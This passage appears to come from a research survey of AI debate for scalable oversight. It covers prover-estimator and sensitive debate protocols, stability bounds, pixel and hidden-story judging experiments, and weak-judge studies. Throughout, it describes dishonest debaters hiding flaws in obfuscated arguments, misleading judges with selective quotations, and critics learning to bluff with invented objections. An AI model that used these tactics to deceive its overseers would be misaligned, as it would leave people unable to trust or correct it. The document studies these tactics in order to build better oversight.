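*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way to keep the shorter, recursive debate. Suppose Alice claims that a large number has no factor in any of 1,000 intervals. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks the same kind of question about the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If the copy claims an interval has no factor when it does, Bob reveals the factor, which shows that Alice makes claims she can't support.

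This requires Bob to create a question whose answer only he knows and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. He can't do this for some problems. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. If the task is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can choose the input first and calculate the output. But if the task is to find a string that, together with a given string, produces one fixed output, he has no shortcut, and it's hard to produce even one solved example.

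A commenter pointed out that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question was about as hard as the original, and that the researchers didn't know how to formalise that condition.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

In both kinds of recursive debate so far, Bob has to say where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice must then show that one of his estimates is wrong.

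Barnes and Christiano had already let debaters state probabilities, and found that this required different scoring. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the true outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities. Prover-estimator debate also rewards accuracy, but does so in every round, before anyone knows the truth.

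At the start, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then works as follows:

1. There is a current claim, for which Bob has already given a probability p.
2. Alice says that p is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q parts. A rule that everyone accepts determines whether the claim is true once the truth of each part is known.
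4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
5. A program draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule. Let z be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
6. Alice receives z − p if she said "too low", p − z if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever she gains.
7. Alice picks one part, which becomes the next claim, together with Bob's probability for it.

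In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces z. Rewards increase by a constant factor each round, and Alice also gets a small initial reward that depends on how well her answer matches Bob's first estimate.

Now apply this to the argument with 1,000 steps. Alice splits it into ten parts of 100 steps, then splits one of these into ten parts of ten, and one of those into single steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong, so he gives it a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the ten parts is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every part a probability of 0.9. He divides his remaining doubt equally in the same way in later rounds. If Alice always says that his estimate is too low, her average gains, before the rewards are scaled, are:

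| Claim in dispute | Bob's probability | Average gain if one step is false and Alice can't locate it | Average gain if every step is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 step | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |

In the last row of the third column, for example, Alice gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. Obfuscation no longer helps her, because she would gain from it only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is, and she doesn't.

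#### What Bob needs to know

The example is easy for Bob because all the parts are equally doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth well enough to profit. This Bob needs computation proportional to

q · 2³ᑫ · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question, d the number of levels of splitting, and η the profit that Alice may still make. The researchers describe this as comparable to Alice's own effort, provided that q is a small constant. With three parts, 2³ᑫ is 512. With ten, it is more than a billion.

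The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. It constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, so training would have to find Bob some other way.

Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. Suppose she knows which of the 1,000 steps is false. She can follow that step to the last round, say that Bob's estimate of 0.999 is too high, and gain 0.999, even though her original answer was wrong. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob are the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, he would expect her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

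### Stability

The last column of the table shows the drawback of this protection. There, every step is true and Bob is lying about the conclusion, but honest Alice earns only 0.001. Bob can spread his lie across so many estimates that none of them is far from the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a reward for honesty only if the argument is stable. In plain words, small errors in the parts must not cause a large error in the whole. More exactly, let z be the list of correct answers to the parts, and M(z) the conclusion that follows from them. Replace z with a random list z′ in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be related to each other in any way. The argument is ρ-stable at this point if, for every ε > 0 and every such z′,

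P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ · ε.

The condition has to hold for every split that the debate might reach. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument, and ρ never has to exceed the number of parts, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one answer is wrong. For an argument that needs all of its q parts, ρ is exactly q, because Bob can pick one part at random and make it false. Each answer is then wrong with probability 1/q, and the conclusion is always wrong.

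By contrast, a debate might be about whether most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To reverse that conclusion, Bob has to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies. Even if he spreads his doubts evenly, he must give each of them a probability of at most 0.75 of being sound. Alice picks one that she knows is sound, says "too low", and gains 0.25 if the judge confirms it. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

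The protocol makes each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, so that if Bob lies for several rounds and then switches to the truth, Alice gains more from the contradiction between his old and new estimates than she lost earlier. If Alice knows all the answers and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however Bob plays. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels of splitting, this is 1/256, or about 0.004. The 1,000-step argument earns only a quarter of that even when it is true, so it falls below the standard.

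A developer could allow the argument by setting ρ to 10, but the guaranteed reward would fall to 0.0001. Bob would need more computation to keep a dishonest Alice's gain below this amount. Getting a useful training signal would take on the order of ρᵈ debates, here 1,000, which is no better than guessing a step in the original game. Prover-estimator debate is more efficient only when arguments have many parts but a small ρ.

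The protocol originally defined stability using the probability of each part given the others, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses each part's overall probability instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as co-authors, found and corrected the error.

### Making fragile arguments lose at once

Chen, Li and Xun later worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again splits her claim into parts, but now states whether each part is true. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately, even if her claim is true. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, weighted by its importance, and the debate moves to that part. After d levels, the judge checks the one remaining claim.

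Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim holds if a majority do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one by picking at random. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance can be as low as 1 in 50. The check on sensitivity rules out claims like the second.

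For other rules of inference, Bob finds the right weights by solving an optimisation problem. He gives each part i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, and makes the total as small as possible, subject to

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion.

The smallest possible total is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in the stability condition. Bob picks each part with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's claim is false, reversing all her false answers would change the conclusion. The weights of those answers add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

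With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching a false claim is 1 in 64 per debate, so about 190 debates would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. For a conclusion that needs every one of 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000 and Bob is back to guessing.

Bob only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion, not whether any part is true. This also makes the guarantees stronger than in prover-estimator debate, where the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's and the protection holds only on average across questions. In the new protocol, the same strategy works for Bob against any Alice and on every question. An honest Alice who has a sufficiently robust argument and knows the answers always wins, whatever Bob does. The researchers expect this to make training more stable, but they haven't trained any models with the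 protocol.

#### In what sense the protocol is optimal

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls the protocol instance-optimal. This means that no other protocol can do substantially better on any particular argument, rather than only on the hardest ones. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least

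(1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

judgements. For ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, this comes to 58. The protocol's 190 debates are within a small factor of this, although its requirement grows slightly faster when the acceptable error rate shrinks.

The bound allows for a strong checker, since it treats Bob and the judge as a single party that sees the whole argument and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers. But it also assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, and that the only way to learn the judge's answer to one is to ask. Mathematicians have more powerful methods for checking a computation whose inner workings they can inspect, but using these on human judgement would require something like reading the program that produces it.

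Real debaters can often predict a judgement without asking. If Bob recognises the false step, he can go straight to it, because the guarantee for honest Alice doesn't depend on his choosing at random. The bound therefore describes Bob's worst case, in which he knows that something is wrong but has no idea where. The researchers suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't have one.

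### True claims that lose

Under either of the newer protocols, a true claim can lose because Alice has no robust argument for it. She needs only one, and training should teach her to prefer it, but for some claims she may not be able to find one. Barnes, who with Christiano had described the original problem, commented that requiring stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose every step has to be correct. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020, which were about telling correct but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones. Rejecting both kinds is safe but doesn't tell them apart.

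For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that debaters could write machine-checkable proofs and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on evidence. This would remove many fragile arguments, since a computer can check a million steps without error. It wouldn't help with a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but people have to judge what the words mean.

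Enough evidence can make an argument more robust. Five independent sources that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority about 99% of the time. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) reported a proof, using an earlier definition of stability, that stable arguments exist whenever the claims at the bottom have enough independent evidence. They also doubted whether a judge could tell if pieces of evidence are really independent. If all five sources copied the same report, their majority would be right only 90% of the time.

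Some knowledge may have no compact argument to support it. A model might learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without seeing any translations. Its translations could be right, but the reasons would be spread across all the text it learned from. Barnes mentioned this as a counterexample to the hope that there is a short, stable argument for anything debaters know, but acknowledged that such cases may be rare.

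No experiment has measured how common stable arguments are. The papers on all three protocols are theoretical, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have such arguments. The closest evidence comes from the physics debates of 2020. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments from them, each with less than half of the tree filled in. These already had about 20 to 30 claims, and many of those claims could each undermine the conclusion if wrong. To side with the honest debater on one of the arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. If 30 independent claims each had a 99% chance of being true, they would all be true only 74% of the time.

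But these were a few arguments that people made about questions chosen to be tricky, and better debaters might have found stronger arguments. Barnes later thought it plausible that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought her method for constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every kind of claim.

Irving wrote that the experiments since then had too little statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and requiring very reliable answers instead of a statistically significant gain over a baseline. A test that uses many short, easy debates may never give a debater the space or the incentive to build a long argument with a hidden flaw.

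The safety case by Buhl and colleagues lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. Jacob Pfau, who worked on it, proposed a data set to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge would decide whether the proof uses another particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is equally correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

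## Keeping the judge uninformed

Experimenters restrict the judge as well as the advisors, most often by hiding the material that a question is about. In 2018, most AI systems still reasoned worse than the people who would judge them, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. Hiding the material also makes results easier to interpret, because a judge who can't answer the question alone needs the debaters' help to do better than guessing.

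The judge is in the same position on some real questions. Nobody could read the whole internet to find its best article about cats, for example, even with full access. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters show the judge small pieces of such material, provided the pieces are genuine. If two debaters disagree about how a coin landed and neither can show the coin, the judge learns nothing from the debate.

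### A judge that sees six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried this with images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise digits from four or six random pixels, not counting blank ones, and had then frozen. The game works as follows:

1. Two debaters see the whole image. The researchers make one of them honest and the other a liar.
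2. Each debater names a digit.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel to the judge. They may not reveal blank pixels.
4. After four or six pixels, the judge decides which of the two digits fits better.

A debater can't lie about a pixel, but the liar can pick pixels that make the digit look like a different one. Neither debater was a trained model. A search algorithm chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge, so both sides exploited the judge about as well as they could. The results were as follows:

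| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

On its own, the judge had to choose among ten digits, whereas in the last column it compared only two per game. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies worked. Winning an image was therefore harder for the honest debater than winning a single game, because it had to be able to defeat every lie.

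With four pixels, most of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a digit. Otherwise, the liar can wait to see which false digit the revealed pixels fit. Cross-examination removes a similar freedom when it makes a debater settle on one meaning for a word.

The lies that still worked mostly involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because the rules didn't let debaters reveal blank pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

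They also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters can talk and draw rectangles, and each may reveal one pixel per debate. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. Bob claims that the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around that spot. The dispute narrows to the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

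Revealing one pixel is enough to support many statements that nobody checks. If Alice lies about any pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can assume she told the truth. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

### The hidden-story studies

Most later experiments with an information gap used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mainly science-fiction stories. For the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story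 and the arguments, which let them search the text but not read it all.

Depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer, the workers' accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with quotations added, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments didn't and may have slightly lowered accuracy. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they had started ignoring the arguments because they didn't trust them.

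Longer arguments and extra quotations also swayed the workers. Ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and each extra quotation added 4.2 points. Arguments for correct answers weren't significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length didn't indicate which answer was correct.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently and so hadn't pointed out the flaws in each other's cases. In a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a counter-argument to each argument. They also selected the better-performing half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement.

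Arguments and counter-arguments didn't help these judges either. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the error rate was about 13% to 14% with or without the arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without the arguments was statistically significant.

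Michael and colleagues changed several things at once in their 2023 study. They hid the story completely from the judge, used questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context, and let the judge question the debaters. Most of the debaters were experienced members of New York University's debate team. In each debate, the two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation.

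The judge decided when to stop, and received the score

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops immediately and says 50% scores −1. Going from 80% to 85% certainty is worth about 0.11 on average if the judge's confidence is accurate, so it pays to ask for another round. Going from 95% to 96% is worth only 0.04, less than the round costs. Without this charge, judges could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

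Judges were more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy (84% against 74%), even though they saw less of the story. Debaters quoted less per round than consultants, finished in 2.7 rounds on average instead of 4.0, and revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to rely on evidence because nobody has reason to believe their claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other settings, where judges would have scored better by giving even odds at the start.

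One of those settings was debate with GPT-4, where judges were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% after consultancies with GPT-4. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, persuading them of the wrong answer only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. It also debated poorly, often repeating quotations and seldom responding to its opponent. We can therefore learn little from this comparison about models that can argue well.

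Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models on the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between models, compared with 60% without any help or access to the story. For weaker model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, by generating several arguments and keeping the best, or by having a model criticise and revise a draft. The judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

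Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained a model to win debates against itself. Judges also became more accurate as these debaters became better at winning, but not as consultants became better at persuading over several turns. The study had two improved kinds of consultancy, both with consultants on opposite sides who don't respond to each other. The judge's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

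| What the judge reads | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Two consultants, judged separately | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Two consultants, read together | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| A debate | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. The judge got most of this benefit just from reading a case for each answer, as the debaters' responses to each other added 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. In a further test, judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. Much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to debate may therefore have come from hearing both sides.

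### Quotations the judge can trust

A judge who can't see the source needs to know which statements about it are genuine. Michael and colleagues solved this with certified quotations. When a debater copies a passage from the story, the software highlights it in yellow so the judge knows it is word for word. The judge's screen also lists the quoted passages in the order they appear in the story, so a debater can't easily rearrange events.

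The check covers only the words, so the debater still chooses which passage to quote, where to cut it off and what to say it means. One question that Parrish and colleagues used was about the main concern of a fictional alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same passage, in which the ship's machine begs a man not to hurt himself because this would displease its masters. One writer took the passage literally, and the other presented the masters' wish for undamaged captives as typical of bounty hunters.

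The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. The honest debater in the image experiment had the same difficulty, because it couldn't show a blank pixel. When the rules allow only positive evidence, a debater can't demonstrate that something is missing. An opponent can at least say that bounty hunters don't appear and challenge the other side to quote a passage where they do. A judge who hears only the dishonest advisor has to think of that challenge without help. A word search would settle this case, but it wouldn't help if the dispute were about what a scene implied.

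Leaving out evidence is the more common problem, and it contributed to about half of the failed consultancies in the 2023 study. Careful questioning sometimes uncovered the missing evidence, but Michael and colleagues expect this to become harder as sources get longer. In a debate, the opponent can quote whatever the liar left out, so certified quotations are much more useful to a judge when both sides can provide them.

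When there is no hidden text, debaters can use other kinds of evidence instead of quotations. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes debaters who support factual claims with links to scientific papers or with code that the judge can run. According to the talk, this is why training debaters to win doesn't immediately lead them to make things up. But such evidence is harder to verify than a quotation. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a paper but not that the paper is right, and a program can pass the tests a debater chose while failing others.

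### The objection from Kenton and colleagues

The hidden-story studies show that debaters can pass information to a judge who lacks it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues argued that experiments should also cover other ways AI systems may surpass people, "not only information asymmetry". They therefore compared debate on several kinds of two-answer question. For some, only the debaters could read the relevant text. For others, including tests of mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker model.

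Debate clearly improved on the judge's unaided answers only where the researchers had hidden the text. Hiding the text makes debate look good partly because the judge does so badly alone. A judge who hasn't seen a story is close to guessing, so even a few genuine quotations help. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, quotations raised accuracy without any useful argument. A judge who already has all the material can gain only if the debaters help it reason, and a good case for the wrong answer may lead it to abandon a right one.

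The hidden-story results still matter for real information gaps, such as when a supervisor can't read a million lines of code. The tests without hidden material come closer to simulating a difference in reasoning ability, but in the 2024 study they were also limited because the researchers hadn't trained the debaters.

### Weaker judges who see everything

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported largely negative initial results from experiments on programming and reasoning tasks in which each of two advisors chose its own position. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the advisors' answers, with no transcript, worked at least as well as either method. When both advisors were wrong, the judge tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible, and debate made this worse. They later stopped having two advisors propose solutions, because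 an advisor whose reward depends only on its own answer has no reason to engage with the other.

With Goyal, they then tested a different game, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic reasons about it before agreeing or disagreeing. Both may then write rebuttals, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison game, a consultant writes a solution and explains it over several turns, with no critic. In both games, the judge sees the full problem and solution and is a smaller or older model than the advisors.

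#### Macro-F1

They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which, like the Matthews correlation coefficient, exposes a judge who agrees too easily. Suppose 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 60%, although it has not identified a single error. The F1 score is calculated for one class of solution at a time:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN).

For the class of correct solutions, TP is the number of correct solutions accepted, FP the number of wrong ones accepted, and FN the number of correct ones rejected. The judge that accepts everything scores 75 out of 100 on this class. For the class of wrong solutions, TP is the number of wrong solutions rejected, FP the number of correct ones rejected, and FN the number of wrong ones accepted. This judge scores 0 on that class because it never rejects anything. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores,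 here 37.5.

The May 2026 version covered five pairings of advisors and judge on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three pairings and showed no significant gain in the other two. In the programming pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, so 7 to 16 points is a fairer range for the three gains.

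A version rewritten in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds three pairings on mathematics. The table shows macro-F1 out of 100, with the advisors' model named before the judge's:

| Task and models | Solution only | Full consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
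| Programming: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

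According to the June version, debate beats full consultancy in five of the eight pairings. But the new mathematics results look weaker against the first column, where the judge reads only the solution. Debate's gain for the larger Qwen models falls from 15.5 points to 4.9, and the gain for gpt-oss disappears. Judges did worse in mathematics when the consultant explained further, apparently because the explanations led them to accept wrong solutions. A developer could avoid this without a debate by not letting the consultant explain. On the puzzles and in the successful programming pairing, debate still beats the solution alone by 15 points or more.

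#### Objections to the measure and the game

Julian Michael, lead author on the 2023 hidden-story study, questioned the use of macro-F1. The measure favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even if those verdicts are random. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who randomly accepts half of them scores 50, while one who randomly accepts 90% scores only about 40. Since judges agree more readily with a lone consultant, the measure could make debate appear better than it is.

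The researchers checked this for the successful programming pairing by calculating the scores that random verdicts would produce at the same acceptance rates. Debate would have scored 49.8 and consultancy 48.7, a gap of about one point, compared with the 14 they observed. Ordinary accuracy also improved in all five successful pairings, though by less: about 11 points on the puzzles, 7.6 in programming, and 5.0 and 2.5 in mathematics. The choice of measure therefore affects the size of the improvement but did not create it.

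Michael also objected that the game isn't adversarial, because the critic may agree with the proposer. He thought it was closer to assisting a grader. The researchers accepted that it isn't adversarial and plan to train models on both this game and the zero-sum version. Until then, their results are evidence about critics who try to give the right verdict, not about critics who win by defeating the proposer.

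#### When a critic helps

Most of the benefit came from catching errors. In the three successful pairings of the May version, debate made judges accept wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the others:

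- The critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution.
- The judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it as testimony.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge was already about as good at checking solutions as the critic, so it had little to gain from the debate. The results can't be explained by whether the advisors found checking a solution easier than finding one, because this was true in all five pairings. The advisors solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

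To test the second condition, the researchers read transcripts and recorded whether judges had worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, judges did so 78% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of consultancies but only 16% to 31% of debates. The smallest Qwen judge also did so less often when there was a critic, so hearing a second opinion seems to have led both judges to do less of their own reasoning.

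Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The researchers also identified the conditions after seeing the results, so the conditions would be more convincing if they correctly predicted the outcome for new models.

The June version casts some doubt on the second condition. In the successful programming pairing, the judge identified 87.5% of cases correctly when the critic was right but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The critic is presumably wrong more often on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway. Even so, *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though it was prompted to verify the solution itself. The judge and critic also came from the same family of models, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes.

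If the judge mostly adopts the critic's opinion, its verdicts are only as good as the critic's. This works when the critic is trying to be right, but it would be dangerous in training that rewards the critic for winning, because the critic would learn to object whether or not there is an error. The weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment believed many such invented objections.

#### One critique is enough, at least for a verdict

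Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings of the May version, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In mathematics, they reduced the smallest judge's macro-F1 from 62.5 to 57.5. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend grading answers with a procedure that uses less computation, in which the judge reads one solution and one critique. In programming, a second consultant didn't help as much as the critic, so the critic's benefit didn't come simply from using more computation.

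There was little for a rebuttal to correct, perhaps because these debaters hadn't learned to exploit the judge. Arcadia Alignment, however, found that rebuttals helped on programming and grid puzzles when it selected the proposer's most persuasive solutions. Elasky and colleagues limit their finding to verdicts. They don't claim that rebuttals would be useless in training, where rebuttals might stop a critic from learning to bluff.

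### What ignorance costs the judge

A judge who knows nothing about a question has few mistaken beliefs for a debater to exploit. In the 2023 study, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Not knowing the story didn't fully protect them, because they still had expectations about how people behave and how stories usually go. Michael and colleagues attribute 29% of the wrong verdicts after debates partly to a dishonest debater who played to a false intuition. They did not test judges with strong views.

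However, an uninformed judge has few ways to catch a bluff. It can trust a certified quotation, but it can't tell whether a summary is fair, whether the next paragraph reverses the quotation's meaning, or whether something never happens in the story. It depends on the opponent to point these things out, and the opponent needs a chance to do so. In a third of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had ended the debate after the first round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the decisive point. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations, which would take little extra effort.

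A judge won't necessarily check everything it is shown. The gpt-oss judge could see the whole program but usually relied on the advisors anyway. Hiding the program from that judge might have done little harm, but a judge that does its own checking would have lost its main defence against a false objection.

Outside experiments, there is seldom a good reason to hide useful material from the judge. One exception may be an answer that is dangerous to read. Irving and colleagues suggest that if Bob proposes a long document that would have harmful consequences, Alice could warn the judge while most of the document stays hidden. The judge would then have to decide from the parts the debaters reveal, so this would be safe only if Alice could support her warning with a short passage.

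A designer can also change what the judge sees partway through. In a pilot for their second study, Parrish and colleagues had judges give one verdict after reading the arguments, another after the counter-arguments, and a third after up to five minutes with the story. They used the pilot to select judges and set time limits. Researchers could use the same sequence to measure how often a debate misleads judges who then find the truth in the text, and on which kinds of claim.

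## Simple judging procedures

A judge asked which side of a debate made the better case can be swayed by length, tone and confidence. Designers have therefore tried narrower questions, such as whether one disputed claim holds, whether the final answer is correct, whether a claim has passed a fixed series of checks, or whether the evidence is conclusive. A narrower question gives debaters less to manipulate, but the verdict then depends more on the judge answering that question correctly.

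### Deciding one disputed claim

In the physics debates of 2019, Barnes and colleagues didn't want judges to weigh two long arguments against each other. Their rules narrow the debate to one small dispute:

1. One debater defends a claim, and the other defends an objection to it.
2. Both write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims.
3. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can object to a supporting claim or to how the argument fits together.
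4. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
5. If there are challenged objections, one of them becomes the subject of the next round.
6. When no challenges remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides whether the latest claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.
7. Whoever wins this last round wins the whole debate.

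Their prime-number example for cross-examination follows these rules. The dispute starts with whether there are eight or nine primes up to 20 and narrows to whether one or two lie between 5 and 10. The judge then only has to check a handful of numbers to see that the debater who said nine is wrong.

Both sides have to present an argument because dishonest debaters often won by controlling how the problem was broken down. Each of their claims could be true even though the breakdown was misleading. A judge who looks only at the last claim would miss this, so the honest debater has to be able to object to the breakdown as well.

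If several objections are open, someone has to choose which one decides the debate. Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose, to be conservative. Suppose the honest debater has a 99% chance of winning on each of four objections and a 70% chance on a fifth, which the judge finds confusing. The honest debater would win 93% of the time if the objection were chosen at random, but 70% of the time if its opponent chose.

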